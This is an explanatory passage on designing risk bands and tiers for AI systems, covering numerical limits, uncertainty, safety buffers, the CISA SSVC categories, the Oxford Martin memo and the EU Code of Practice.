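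Some legal bands rest on rights rather than expected losses. The AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, such as systems that lead to people being treated badly in one setting because of how they behaved in an unrelated one. A lawmaker who thinks nobody should be treated this way doesn't need to estimate the loss or weigh it against the owner's profit. Similarly, a job applicant has the same claim to fair treatment whether a tool ranks twenty people or two million. When a band protects rights like these, it can be based on the type of use and still pass the same-action test, even though the expected losses within it vary widely.

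Ziosi and colleagues report that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify. They describe alternatives, such as checking how each option would perform in many possible futures, but these methods are largely untested for frontier AI. They also describe a principle from established risk management that an organisation can accept a risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. This makes more sense for financial risks than for risks to people's rights, because making a lending system fairer doesn't compensate an applicant who was discriminated against by a hiring tool.

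Measurement still matters when a band is based on rights. The owner of the hiring tool can measure how often it wrongly rejects people in each group, and needs to do so to find out whether the tool is discriminating.

### Rules for a better band

**Bands should have numerical limits where possible.** *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion about a model. Such agreement is easier with a stated probability or loss than with a word such as "significant". Readers also need to see the limits. Sutherland and colleagues found some evidence that people understand a matrix better when the details are on its axes than in a separate key.

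Limits between risk bands are most useful where the right action changes, but no set of limits suits every decision. For example, a safeguard that removes 90% of expected loss breaks even at an expected loss of about $5,600 a year if it costs $5,000 a year, and at about $22,200 if it costs $20,000. Designers should therefore choose limits for the decisions their organisation makes most often.

**The estimate and its uncertainty should appear beside the band.** CVSS scores for software flaws are meant to be accurate to within half a point, and the critical band starts at 9.0. Spring and colleagues calculate that, if errors follow a normal distribution, a flaw that scores 8.9 has about a 60% chance of being high and a 40% chance of being critical. Someone who sees only "high" can't tell how close the flaw is to the critical band.

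**Fix the actions in advance.** The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses its own version of the decision-tree method. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* has four bands named after what an organisation should do:

| Band | When to fix the flaw | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| Track | On the normal update schedule | Reassess if new information appears |
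| Track* | On the normal update schedule | Watch more closely for changes |
| Attend | Sooner than the normal schedule | Involve supervisors |
| Act | As soon as possible | Involve supervisors and senior leaders |

The limits between bands also need to be set in advance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own risk tolerance under the EU's Code of Practice but can't adjust it freely just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires them to record how and why they made each change.

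**Risk bands need a rule for borderline cases.** Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers, which place a system in the higher tier when its estimated risk is close to the boundary. The buffer should be larger when measurements are less accurate and when the tier is more severe.

A buffer isn't always worth its cost. Suppose the retailer's best estimate of a hazard's expected loss is $10,000 a year, but the true figure could be as high as $30,000. Under a cautious rule, the retailer would buy the $20,000 safeguard. It would waste $11,000 a year if the best estimate is right and gain only $7,000 if the highest figure is right. Buffers make more sense when underestimating a risk could cause much more harm than overestimating it, as with catastrophes.

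**Bands are worth testing on independent assessors.** Before publishing their method, Spring and colleagues had six analysts rate nine software flaws, once as a supplier and once as an organisation using the software. Agreement on the recommended action was weak, with a kappa of 0.23 in the supplier role and 0.30 in the user role. The analysts agreed much more on whether attackers were already exploiting a flaw (0.81) than on its effect on safety (0.12).

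The version of kappa used here makes agreement look somewhat worse than it was, because it treats a small disagreement like a large one. When the analysts rated a flaw in the role of supplier, no two of them differed by more than one step on a scale of four actions. But five of the six analysts had designed the method, so outsiders might agree less. The trial showed the designers which questions were unclear. They made about ten changes, including dropping a question about how valuable a product is to its supplier, but they didn't repeat the test to see whether agreement improved.

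Ratings need scheduled reviews because they can go out of date without any change to the model, for example when someone discovers a new jailbreak. Under the European Commission's chapter, developers must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if something such as a serious incident or a near miss gives them reason to think that a framework no longer works.

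The retailer could apply all of these rules to its refund agent in a short record, after testing its definitions on a few assessors:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Band | Medium, with a score of 5 (expected loss of $1,000 to $100,000 a year) |
| Best estimate | $12,000 a year (0.03 × $400,000) |
| Plausible range | $2,000 to $80,000 a year, for a likelihood of 0.005 to 0.2 |
| Action | Run the agent with a monthly review |
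| Borderline rule | Get a second, independent rating, because the highest likelihood would make the hazard high |
| Next review | In 12 months, or sooner after an attack or a change of model |

### The Oxford memo on risk tiers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published its memo in June 2025, after consulting experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Caputo and colleagues call it groundwork for a "gold standard" and say a complete standard needs more research.

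They prefer tiers based on the probability and severity of harm wherever analysts can estimate both. In their example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable and a 95% chance unacceptable. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate for this approach because it has mature methods, a record of past attacks to use as a baseline, and systems for reporting incidents. They also expect AI to cause minor cyber harms before major ones, which would give analysts early evidence.

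When estimates are too uncertain or a harm is hard to quantify, the memo recommends tiers based on scenarios. Analysts choose a representative set of scenarios, including failed safeguards, effects on society and unexpected interactions between systems. The highest tier corresponds to a scenario that occurs in full, and lower tiers to one that occurs in part. The memo doesn't make clear whether the harm must have happened. To prevent harm, a developer would have to place a model in the highest tier when tests show that it could bring about the whole scenario.

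Tiers based only on capabilities are the last resort. Capability tests are fairly simple to run, but they can miss risks when a model's abilities are uneven, and they don't show how much harm would follow if safeguards failed. They also provide little information about who might misuse the model, so Caputo and colleagues want government bodies such as AI security institutes to supply threat information.

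Developers would assign tiers repeatedly. Before training, they would forecast a model's abilities from its planned computing power, data and design, and immediately put in place the security that the forecast tier requires. They would check the forecast during training, test the finished model, and test it again after adding safeguards. After release, they would reassess it if new tools made it more capable or new attackers appeared. To save work, evaluators might test only one model from each group of similar older models, if research shows that such models improve in similar ways.

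Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to link tiers to safeguards:

- **A risk budget.** The company may choose any safeguards that bring the risk down to an acceptable level. This rewards cheap and effective safeguards.
- **Mandatory safeguards.** The regulator requires particular measures for each tier. This may be better while knowledge about safeguards is poor, or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to balance cost and risk.

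A risk budget gives a company no reason to add a cheap safeguard once its system is in an acceptable tier. The British rule that companies must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable avoids this problem, because it can require further measures even when the risk is already below the upper limit. According to the memo, some systems may also be so dangerous, and their safeguards so easy to remove, that companies shouldn't deploy them at all.

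Caputo and colleagues recommend concentrating on harm until researchers can measure both harms and benefits better, though a system's benefits might eventually justify accepting more risk. They want governments and the public, rather than companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable. Participants in the meeting agreed that the current division of responsibility between companies, governments and outside evaluators was probably not the best.

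### Where experts disagree

Koessler and colleagues advise relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, which is nearly the opposite of the memo's order. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers, and they differ partly because the memo describes a standard to work towards. But a developer rating a model's cyber risk this year would estimate attacks and losses if it followed the memo, and would mainly check what the model can do if it followed Koessler and colleagues.

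In 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* judged that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were too new for good quantitative analysis. SaferAI's later estimates for cyberattacks weaken this objection to quantifying the risks, but they are only illustrative, so they don't remove it.

It is also debatable whether cybersecurity is the best place for numbers. Spring and colleagues argue that numbers are more useful when data are available and people agree on how to measure, and that managing software flaws meets neither condition. They therefore use categories for both the questions and the results. Their argument is strongest for the damage that one flaw would do to a particular organisation, and weaker for the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw, which EPSS already predicts.

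### How far the EU Code follows these rules

The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, a few weeks after the Oxford memo, contains several of these rules. It requires developers to set measurable tiers, include a safety margin, carry out regular reviews and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. In their reports on individual models, they must also explain what could invalidate their case for accepting the risk. The Code is voluntary, and Ziosi and colleagues reported in February 2026 that companies often left out the safety margin when applying their thresholds.

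The tiers in the European Commission's chapter put capabilities first and leave risk estimates optional, which departs from the memo's order of preference. Developers must separately estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the Code allows an estimate to be a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer can therefore comply without attaching a probability or a loss to any of its tiers.

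The Code requires methods of estimating risk that are at least "state of the art", so if numerical ranges became the state of the art for cyber risk, a one-word estimate might no longer be enough, even without a change to the Code's text. But The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art, who must be involved in deciding, or how to resolve competing claims. Until someone settles those questions, a developer can argue that its one-word estimate meets the standard.
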